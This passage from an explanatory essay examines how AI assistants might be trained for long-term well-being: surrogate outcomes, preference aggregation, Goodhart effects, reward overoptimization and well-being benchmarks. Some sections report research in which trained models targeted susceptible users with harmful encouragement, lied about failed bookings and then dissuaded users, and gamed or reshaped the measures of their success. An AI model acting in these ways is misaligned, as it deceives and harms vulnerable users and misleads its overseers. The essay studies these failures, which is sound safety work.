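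Even with enough answers, the company has to work out which replies made the difference, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. A user may have read several hundred replies by the end of three months, but the survey gives only one number. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this problem, at very different costs.

The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features do lead to better outcomes. The most expensive is to compare whole series of conversations and prefer those that ended with less regret. In between is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. It allows a reward for every reply:

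reward for a reply = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

Suppose the prediction starts at 5.0, moves to 5.6, 5.2 and 6.0 after three replies, and the person's real answer is 6.2. The replies earn 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8, and a final correction adds 0.2. The total is 1.2, which is the real answer minus the starting prediction. The predictions in between don't affect this total, so the assistant gains nothing by raising the prediction temporarily. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards of this form don't change which behaviour is best.

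That guarantee depends on the final correction. If training finishes before the real answer arrives, the last prediction has to replace it, and the assistant learns any mistake the prediction contains. The method also doesn't help anyone decide whether contentment after three months was the right thing to ask about.

### When an early signal is good enough

Suppose a company tries two styles of reply for users who have fallen out with a friend. In one, the system agrees with the user, and in the other, it asks how the friend might see the dispute.

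| Style | Approval (1 to 7) | Users who contact the friend within a week | Contentment with friendships after three months (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | **5.9** | 30% | 6.3 |
| Questioning | 5.4 | **50%** | **6.7** |

Training on approval would select the agreeing style, which is worse for people three months later. Contact with the friend is a much better signal. Suppose that under both styles, people who got in touch average 7.7 after three months and those who didn't average 5.7. The company can then predict the delayed outcome from the first week:

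predicted contentment = 5.7 + 2 × share who got in touch

This gives 6.3 and 6.7, exactly as in the table. The prediction works because the style of reply affects contentment only by changing how many people get in touch. The statistician Ross Prentice stated the general condition for medical trials in 1989. Once we know the early signal, knowing which treatment someone received must tell us nothing more about the final outcome:

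P(outcome | signal, treatment) = P(outcome | signal)

The whole effect on the long-term outcome has to pass through the early signal. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) mentions trials of AIDS drugs, where doctors can count a patient's immune cells long before they know whether the drug prevents deaths. A drug that raised the count but damaged the heart would break this condition. Using many signals makes the condition more plausible, because each can pick up part of the effect that the others miss. Economists call a prediction built from several early signals a surrogate index.

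Suppose the company introduces a pushier style, which persuades 70 per cent of users to get in touch. The formula predicts an average of 7.1. But some of these users apologise to friends who have treated them badly, so the people who get in touch average only 6.5, and the rest, who feel nagged, average 5.5. The actual average is 0.7 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 6.2, which is lower than for the agreeing style. The company could learn this only from another three-month survey, so it has to keep running surveys even after it has a formula that seems to work.

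The formula can also fail if the company learns it from ordinary records instead of an experiment. People with strong friendships may be more likely to ring a friend after a quarrel, and also more content three months later whether or not they ring. If that explains the whole 2-point gap, an assistant that got more people to ring would raise the predicted contentment without making them more content.

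### What recommender systems have learned

Streaming services and other online platforms have worked on a version of this problem for years, because what people click on today poorly predicts whether they will still be customers next year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which Netflix had randomly given users 1,098 different versions of its service. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect on day 63. The conclusions matched those from the full 63 days about 95 per cent of the time, but many versions probably had no clear effect either way, which would make a match more likely. The predictions missed up to 35 per cent of the improvements that the full data would have led Netflix to adopt.

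*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing how to treat different customers, judged by revenue over 18 months. A rule that directly maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. Using early data to predict later revenue, and maximising that prediction, worked better. For an assistant, this suggests that asking people how they feel after a week is worthwhile mainly if someone has checked how well their answers predict later well-being.

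*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) draws on the experience of online platforms. Its simplest way to predict a long-term effect is to multiply the early effect by a conversion factor. If gains in mood after one week usually shrink to a quarter of their size by the third month, a one-week gain of 0.4 points counts as 0.1. Using a single factor means assuming that all effects fade at the same rate, so it would undervalue a reply that led to an awkward week and then a mended friendship.

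*Impatient Bandits* (2025) more cautiously treats early results as imperfect evidence about the delayed reward, not as a substitute for it. The system can start learning immediately and correct itself when the real outcomes come in. This seems a better model for well-being, because nobody is likely to find early signals that capture the whole long-term effect.

However, platforms have mostly predicted revenue or whether customers stay. An assistant trained on those outcomes with the same mathematics would learn to keep a lonely user talking for years. The choice of outcome in the first step therefore matters more than the statistical technique in the fourth.

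### Many users, one reward

A company usually trains one model for everyone, so it also has to combine its users' interests. Rosenfeld and Xu note that alignment research is supposed to benefit the whole population of users but has mostly maximised a single reward, without treating welfare as a design principle. In RLHF, developers commonly pool the raters' choices and fit a reward r to them using this formula:

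P(rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and an advantage of 1 raises it to 73 per cent.

Suppose 80 out of 100 users prefer a breezy reply to a careful one by 1 unit of utility. The other 20 have recently been bereaved and prefer the careful reply by 10 units. If each person chooses according to the formula, the 80 pick the breezy reply 73 per cent of the time and the 20 almost never do. Pooled together, the users choose the breezy reply about 58 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.73), and a reward fitted to this share scores it about 0.34 higher than the careful reply. But the breezy reply's average utility is 1.2 units lower (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2), so pooling has given the difference in reward the wrong sign.

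The minority loses because, as in a majority vote, people's choices reveal very little about how much they care. The problem arises when both groups send the same request. If bereaved users mentioned their loss, the model could learn to answer them differently.

According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), pooled RLHF has, under certain assumptions, the same average effect on people as picking a rater at random for each request and giving the reply that rater would have chosen. A rater who labels ten times as many comparisons as another is ten times as likely to be picked. The company therefore decides how much each person counts when it chooses whom to hire as raters and how much work to give them.

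One advantage of this procedure is that if raters always choose the reply they prefer, none of them can gain by lying. A system that added up the strengths of people's preferences would give the 80 a reason to claim that they cared as much as the bereaved. But Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, picking raters at random achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible total. This happens when a few people care strongly about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes.

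A company might prefer to ensure that every group of users gains something, which is a different aim from maximizing the total gain across users. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference for systems that shorten a list of options before a person chooses from it. In the paper's model, maximizing the total never requires randomness, but sometimes only a system with some randomness can leave every type of user better off than they would be without the system.

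A system can raise the overall success rate while leaving a minority worse off than they would be without it. In a made-up case, three groups, with 40, 40 and 20 per cent of users, each have a different favourite among 100 options. People find their favourite half the time in the full list, and 99 per cent of the time in a list of two that includes it. If the system always shows the favourites of the two larger groups, about 79 per cent of users succeed, but the smallest group never finds its favourite. If it instead picks two of the three favourites at random each time, the overall rate falls to about 66 per cent, but every group succeeds at that rate, which is better than the 50 per cent they would manage alone.

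### Limits on individual harm

Harm to individuals is hard to control by adjusting a model's parameters, because people's welfare depends on those parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues' main result is that the problem becomes much simpler if a designer describes a model by its impact on people.

A hypothetical assistant gives either frank or reassuring replies. Half its requests are about work and half are about health. The table shows how much each of three users gains from a frank reply instead of a reassuring one.

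| Request | Omar | Priya | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Health | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The assistant's impact consists of two numbers, one for each kind of request:

v = 1/2 × (chance of a frank reply − 1/2)

The 1/2 at the front is there because each kind of request makes up half the total. Each number can be anything from −0.25 to 0.25, so the possible impacts form a square. Omar's welfare is 4 × v_work + 2 × v_health, and the others' welfare has the same form. An assistant that tossed a coin would give each of them a welfare of zero.

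The total is 4 × v_work + v_health, which is highest at the corner of the square where the assistant is always frank. Omar then gets 1.5, Priya 1 and Tom −1.25. If the designer requires that nobody fall below zero, a straight line cuts off the part of the square where Tom would. At the best remaining point, which is on that line, the assistant is always frank about work but frank about health only one time in six. Omar now gets 0.67, Priya 0.17 and Tom 0, and the total falls from 1.25 to 0.83.

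The general version replaces frankness with a list of features of replies, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts always form a convex shape with flat sides, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. Computers can therefore quickly find the highest weighted sum of people's welfare by linear optimisation. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up welfare this way. Each limit on harm removes part of the shape. Every impact that remains corresponds to a setting of the model's parameters, so a designer can choose the impact first and then find the model that produces it.

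They also show that a limit on harm works like extra weight for the people it protects. In the example, the limit has the same effect as giving Tom's welfare a weight of 4/3. At that weight, frank and reassuring replies about health score equally, and the limit determines how often to give each.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The features must capture what people care about, the designer must know roughly which requests will come in, and training must not change how the model represents replies internally. Most language model training does change this representation, and the guarantees are then only approximate.

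Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to people's choices about kidney patients, food donations, dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and replies from language models. The language-model data covered 2,387 people and described replies by 15 features. Some people ended up worse off than under random choice, whether the system maximised total welfare, used pooled RLHF or picked raters at random. Limits on harm removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

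Picking raters at random fell short of the best total welfare by an amount that varied with how much people disagreed. The loss was 16 per cent for kidney patients, 26 per cent for language model replies and 42 per cent for the car dilemmas. The car figure deserves some caution because the fitted preferences predicted only 60 per cent of people's choices between two options, compared with about 75 per cent for language model replies. A more flexible formula for utility changed the recommended decisions little, and ignoring it lost at most 4 per cent of welfare in any of the four data sets.

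The limits protect people less than the word "harm" suggests. They apply to each person's average over all requests, so Tom still gets frank replies about work, which he dislikes, because reassuring replies about his health offset them. A right not to be deceived about a diagnosis would need a separate rule. The limits also require only that each person be no worse off than with a coin-tossing assistant, which is a low standard for someone who could have asked a friend.

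The method also implicitly compares people, because it infers how strongly they care from how consistently they choose. A decisive rater therefore seems to have more at stake than a hesitant one.

All these utilities come from preferences between replies. To maximise well-being instead, a designer would need to estimate how each feature of a reply later affects each person's life. Someone can compare twenty pairs of replies in an afternoon, but answering twenty surveys about their life, at one every three months, would take five years. Estimates for groups of similar people are more feasible, and the method allows limits on harm to groups too. However, a group's average can hide a member who is doing badly.

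## How a welfare objective fails under strong optimisation

In the previous section's example, contact with a friend predicted later contentment well until a pushier assistant drove contact up. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) applies the law to measures of happiness. Four different processes can cause the collapse, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

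### Lucky scores and unfamiliar lives

Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of an assistant and launches the one with the highest measured effect on well-being. The measured effect U is the true effect V plus an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve, and the correlation between U and V is 0.5. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The option with the highest U among 1,000 therefore has an expected true effect, V, only about 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

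If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 points of life satisfaction, measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The winner then appears to raise life satisfaction by about 0.65 points, but its true effect is about 0.16. Three quarters of the apparent gain is error, because choosing the highest score favours lucky measurements as well as good assistants. The company would still be right to launch the winner, as long as it didn't promise a gain of 0.65 points. With a million versions, the expected true gain would rise to about 0.24 points, so selecting from more versions still helps when the errors are this well behaved.

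A relationship can also fail outside the range where researchers observed it. Suppose people's contentment depends on the hours h they spend with friends each week:

contentment = 5 + 0.2h − 0.005h²

A survey covers only people who see friends for ten hours or less. Their contentment rises from 5 to 6.5 as the hours increase, and the straight line 5 + 0.15h fits them to within about 0.13 points. A system that maximises this line will schedule as much time with friends as it can. At 40 hours the line predicts 11, which is off the scale, but the true figure is 5, the same as for someone who sees nobody. More answers from similar people would not have revealed the problem, because none of them spent 40 hours with friends. A straight-line formula always reaches its maximum at the edge of what is possible, which is usually where there is the least data.

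### Changing the answer or the person

A system can also raise a score without affecting anyone's life. An assistant that decides when to send its well-being survey can raise the score by sending it on Friday evening instead of Monday morning. The molecular smiley faces that Yudkowsky imagined are an extreme case of this.

The system can also change the person so that the measure is easier to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against a machine that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". An assistant might, for example, convince a lonely woman that hardly anyone has close friends after forty. Her sincere rating of her life could rise from 5 to 7, but she would stop looking for friends. A more accurate survey would not help, because it would correctly record that she is more satisfied.

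### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation with 1,000 assistants assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x². The largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 38 and the second largest about 24, while true effects still have a standard deviation of 1. The version with the largest error nearly always wins, whatever its true effect, and its expected gain is less than 0.1. With a million versions, the expected gain falls to about 0.003.

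*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen in RLHF even when developers use the common safeguard of limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point. They measure this distance as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the original and trained models give every reply the same probability and grows as formerly rare replies become common.

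Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of producing a reply that scores above t. A trained model could behave the same way except that, one time in 1,000, it gives a reply scoring about 10,000. This raises the average score by about 10, with a divergence from the original model of only about 0.02. If it instead gives a reply scoring a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by about 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Users gain almost nothing because the model barely changes, but its average score can be made as high as the developers like. If scores followed a bell curve, the original model would produce such replies so rarely that the divergence would be enormous.

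A single answer from 0 to 10 can be wrong by at most 10 points, but a total over people and years can be wrong by 10,000, for instance if the system misjudges how many future people a plan will benefit. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe but can cause other mistakes. They give the example of a trading program with clipped rewards, which gets no extra reward or penalty for gains or losses beyond the limit. A welfare objective that caps each plan's total could likewise treat a disaster for a thousand people and one for a million as equally bad.

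Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, which seem to have light tails. They scored tens of thousands of texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best text they found in 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, loosening the limit on divergence lets true value rise indefinitely.

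Errors in real measures are probably related to true value. In an example adapted from theirs, a measure is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones (within one standard deviation of the average). No error is heavy-tailed, and the measure is right on average at every level of true value. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling options with large positive errors, so the true gain cannot rise much above one standard deviation, however high the scores go.

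### What happens to trained models

In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues used one reward model, which they called gold, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained proxy models on its judgements and then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it roughly followed this curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

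true reward = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and on how much data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at about 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. It falls back to zero at a divergence of about 55, and beyond that the trained model is worse than the original. A company couldn't tell from the proxy score alone when it had passed the peak.

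Gao and colleagues found that larger language models performed better overall, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. Adding a penalty for divergence raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Some newer methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the quality of the trained model's replies similarly rises and then falls under these methods, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human replies. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

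*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much divergence developers should allow for a given number of comparisons. A proxy learned from few comparisons will probably mislead sooner. This matters for well-being because follow-up surveys produce far fewer answers than thumbs-up buttons. Anderson and colleagues expect training to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or emotional resonance, if nobody measures the delayed outcome.

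These experiments are evidence that over-optimisation occurs with ordinary training methods and doesn't require a superintelligence, but none of them measured anyone's well-being.

### Models that target susceptible users

A system trained on its own users' feedback can also learn which users are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. In another, they asked the model to book a ticket and did not see that the booking tool had failed.

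The model learned to encourage users' harmful habits and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users gave approval for harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice.

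This harm would be easy to miss in an average. If 2 per cent of users each lose three points of life satisfaction, the average falls by 0.06 points. In the trial of 2,000 users described earlier, the typical error in the average change was about 0.04 points, so the company could attribute the loss to chance. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the model that targeted 2 per cent of users and the original.

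Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding general safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

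When the researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, but the result should worry anyone who plans to check a welfare objective by reading a model's explanations.

The experiments used small models that are now old, and the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour more reliably than most real people would. The results show what training can produce when some feedback is exploitable, but not how often deployed assistants behave this way. Anderson and colleagues cite press accounts from 2025 in which assistants affirmed real users' increasingly detached beliefs for days or weeks, and some families called the emergency services. These accounts cannot establish whether training on approval caused the assistants'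 behaviour.

### Which self sets the standard?

Calling an influence manipulative requires a standard for judging it, but the influence may change the person's own standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. The scores below are invented, and "Afterwards" means how Alice would judge each response once it had influenced her.

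| The assistant's response | Alice before | Alice afterwards | Alice on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | **9** | 4 | 6 |
| Reminds her once, then orders | 6 | 7 | **8** |
| Soothes her until she stops worrying about her health | 1 | **9** | 2 |

Each standard selects a different response. Carroll and colleagues express the problem formally by letting θ_t stand for everything about a person at time t that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ. If R_θ(t) is the value of what happens at step t as judged by someone in state θ, the system could maximise any of these:

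before: sum over t of R_θ0(t)

as it happens: sum over t of R_θt(t)

afterwards: sum over t of R_θH(t)

on reflection: sum over t of R_θ*(t)

Here θ0 is the person's state at the start, θH is their state at the end, and θ* is a state the designer treats as authoritative, such as the one the person would be in if fully informed.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now values a day of this content at −100, but after the first day he would be a believer and value it at +100. Over three days, the content scores −300 by his initial standard, +300 by his final standard, and +100 if each day is scored by the standard he holds that day (−100 + 100 + 100). If a day without the content scores zero, a system maximising either of the last two totals would turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

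Mathematics alone can't determine whether to judge by a person's original or later standard. Trusting the original Bob seems right in the conspiracy theory example. But if "conspiracy theories" is replaced with "physiotherapy" for a patient who hates it at first, the later standard seems better, even though the numbers are the same.

Judging everything by a person's initial standard doesn't remove the incentive to influence them either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that scored outcomes by his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, even though he would then rate every day at −10.

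Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem in general. A system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait, which gets attention at first but later loses people's trust. But planning further ahead also makes converting Bob worthwhile, because he has more days to enjoy the result. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if changing a person raises their average reward per step above anything possible without the change, a system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will make the change if it plans far enough ahead. Training on contentment after three months therefore corrects some of the faults of training on immediate approval but strengthens the incentive to influence people slowly.

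### When governments maximise happiness

Governments have long had incentives to manipulate economic statistics. Frey and Stutzer point out that some have improved their unemployment figures by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Several European countries used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the monetary union. Politicians want to be re-elected and to reward their supporters, so a government that promises to maximise happiness has reasons to focus on raising the reported figure rather than improving people's lives.

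Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, list ways a government could raise a national happiness index without making anyone happier. It could leave prisoners out of the survey and include tourists, or follow up with non-respondents in prosperous areas but not in areas of high unemployment. It could also reorder the questions, dismiss very unhappy answers as insincere, or switch to a more favourable index.

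People who report their own well-being may also have incentives to misreport it. Someone on the left might claim to be unhappy to punish a right-wing government, and nobody could prove the claim false. This incentive seems weak in a national survey, because one answer among thousands has almost no effect. It is much stronger with a personal assistant. If a system gives the most help to whoever reports the lowest well-being, a person whose well-being is actually 5 can get more help immediately by reporting 2.

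The evidence for manipulation comes from economic statistics, not from happiness indices that governments have maximised. *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) still gives both incentives as reasons to reject maximising reported well-being. Frey and Stutzer would instead use happiness research to inform voters and improve political institutions. They support publishing a national happiness indicator, preferably several, as long as nobody tries to maximise them.

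### What the remedies cost

Frey and Gallus recommend using several indicators, because politicians find it harder to manipulate many figures and observers can notice when they diverge. An AI company could train on some measures and hold one back as a check. Suppose it scores its 1,000 assistants on two measures that each have a correlation of 0.5 with true well-being and have independent errors. Choosing the assistant with the highest average score gives an expected true gain of about 2.0 standard deviations, against 1.6 for choosing by one measure, so holding the other back reduces the expected gain by about 0.4 standard deviations.

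In return, the company gets a score for the winning model that on average equals the true gain, because the selection did not favour errors in the held-back measure. This works only while the measure stays out of the selection. If the company keeps retraining until a model passes the check, it is selecting on that measure too. The errors in the two measures must also be unrelated. If both measures are questions to the same person, the lonely woman who had given up on friendship might appear better off on both. A count of the friends she has seen would be a better check.

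Another approach is to accept a good enough option instead of the best one, for example by picking at random from the top tenth. The table gives the expected true gain, in standard deviations, for the two kinds of error described above.

| How the company chooses | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of 1,000 | 1.6 | less than 0.1 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0.9 | 0.7 |

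The modest rule gives up almost half the gain when the measure's errors are harmless, but it keeps most of the rest when they are harmful. That makes it a good choice for a designer who doesn't know which kind of error the measure has, although someone goes without help the system could have given. The rule can still select harmful options. If a twentieth of the top tenth are manipulative, the company has a one in twenty chance of launching a manipulative assistant.

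A system could also be uncertain about its objective and ask people before acting. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −12. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Asking someone who will approve the plan if it is good and reject it if it is bad has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Even if that person is wrong a fifth of the time, the expected value of asking is about 3.8. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this reasoning in 2017 as a way to make machines accept being switched off.

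The system loses its incentive to ask as it becomes more confident. At 99 per cent certainty, acting is worth about 9.8 and asking the same fallible person about 7.9, so the system acts. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if the confidence came from a flawed proxy. If the system can persuade the person to approve anything, asking is worth only 1.2 again, even though the plan appears to have consent. Frequent questions also take up people's time, so many users will approve without reading.

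A designer can try to limit the system's influence on people's preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues consider requiring that preferences develop just as they would have without the system. This rule prevents Bob's conversion, but someone has to estimate what Bob would have become on his own. It would also forbid a therapy chatbot from helping people overcome phobias. A more permissive rule allows influence if every self the person could become finds the result at least as good as having no system. Derek's two selves disagree about poetry, but both might welcome help with his tax return. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test, and this is likely to happen whenever a person's possible selves disagree strongly.

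A ban on particular methods is easier to apply. A company can prohibit lies, concealment and the exploitation of known weaknesses while allowing open argument. Some bad influence would remain, since an honest argument can still lead someone to a worse life. But people could still learn and change their minds with the system's help. The ban would also need continual revision, as the booking assistant shows. Once lying no longer raised its reward, the assistant learned in training to make a comment about the weather that worked nearly as well.

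## Testing whether a system improves people's lives

A test for lying would not have caught the booking assistant's remark about the weather. Researchers have tried two broader approaches. A behaviour test checks whether a model acts in ways that experts think are good for people. An outcome test checks whether people who use the model are better off than they would be without it. Behaviour tests are quicker and cheaper because they need no human users, and a company can run them before it releases a model. But they depend on the experts being right about what helps, and a tutor can follow every recommended practice without the pupils learning anything.

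### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models on seven parts of life. Six come from VanderWeele's work: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Gloo, the company that directed the research, added a seventh, faith and spirituality, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

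The benchmark has 1,229 questions, of which 22 per cent cover anatomy, medicine and nutrition and another 22 per cent are moral scenarios. About 70 per cent of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams. The rest ask for advice. Language models playing experts, such as a financial professional, mark the advice by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user could act on it. Experts on other parts of life also mark a reply if they judge it relevant to their area. For example, the relationships expert also marks a reply about retirement savings if it recommends talking to one's family.

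Each part of life therefore has three scores from 0 to 100: for exam questions, for advice on that topic, and for advice on other topics. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean:

score for one part of life = (exam × advice × other topics)^(1/3)

overall score = (product of the seven scores)^(1/7)

This scoring method applies the Nash product to parts of a life instead of to different people, so a very low score in one part is hard to make up elsewhere. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, for a geometric mean of 43. Its overall score was 72 but would be 78 without faith, so the result depends on which parts of life are included. VanderWeele himself treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main parts.

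No model reached 90, the threshold for strong alignment, which Hilliard and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Newer models have replaced most of those they tested, but one result still casts doubt on the method. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 23 per cent of the health exam questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options, while o3 answered 78 per cent correctly. Yet the judges gave the small model's health advice 88 points and o3's 92. They seem to have rewarded a helpful manner much more than medical knowledge.

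### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests models by having another language model play a teenager or an adult and talk with them for six turns. A further language model then judges whether the tested model behaved in a particular way. The benchmark covers 809 such behaviours, called metrics, taken from 26 existing or expert-designed benchmarks. Each metric counts as beneficial or harmful. Guiding a student towards solving a problem independently, for example, is beneficial.

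Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, six for each combination of metric and model. They report that the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. The researchers wrote the scenarios to test particular behaviours, so the second figure doesn't show how often ordinary conversations contain something harmful. The models did well on privacy, creativity and emotional support, and worst on learning and skills, where they showed desirable behaviour 45.9 per cent of the time and avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time.

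Human experts reviewed some of the conversations, and the majority view agreed with the automated judge in 83.3 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.667:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of 50 per cent, the agreement corrected for chance is (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.667. The judge disagreed with the experts in one case out of six, which can distort the results. If the experts are always right, and the judge is as likely to miss a behaviour that is present as to report one that is absent, a recorded rate of 68.7 per cent would mean a true rate of about 78 per cent. A caption in another version of the paper describes the expert review as "planned", so the agreement figure needs confirming.

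The models' rankings also changed with the weights given to different metrics. Suppose one model shows 75 per cent of desirable behaviours and avoids 45 per cent of undesirable ones, while another scores 65 per cent on both. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, by 65 to 60. If desirable behaviour gets three quarters of the weight, the first scores higher, by 67.5 to 65. Even with equal weights, the ranking of the ten models depends mostly on how well they avoid undesirable behaviour, because they differed by 38.6 percentage points on that metric but by only 15.9 in showing desirable behaviour.

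### What simulated users cannot show

ImpactBench measures behaviour that researchers expect to affect well-being, although the project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, presents it as measuring AI's impact on human well-being. Its users are simulated, so the judge can read what the assistant wrote but has no later outcomes to check, such as how a student does in an exam or whether a lonely man calls or neglects his friends after the sixth turn.

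A short scenario may also leave out facts that affect whether a behaviour is good for someone. Writing a letter for a student who needs to practise may hold the student back, but writing the same letter for a nurse after a long shift may just save her time. A judge model may share the tested models' assumptions about such cases, and six turns are too few to show effects that build up over time.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much people's responses to an AI system can change after a first conversation. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior toward users. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session,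 people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

People's attachment did not fade as their enjoyment did. Those who used relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. Yet four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological and social health. A company that relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying these models and learned nothing about attachment.

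### Trials of personal advice and daily use

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most received advice about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of the advice group said they had followed the advice. About 60 per cent of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's tips about hobbies.

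The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where each had started. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Letting the model see personal information about participants slightly improved their later well-being compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with talking about hobbies.

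The researchers screened every reply for harmful advice and flagged only 0.09 per cent as potentially harmful. The model behaved well by that standard, but its advice had no detectable lasting benefit. The trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither helped, because every participant talked to a chatbot.

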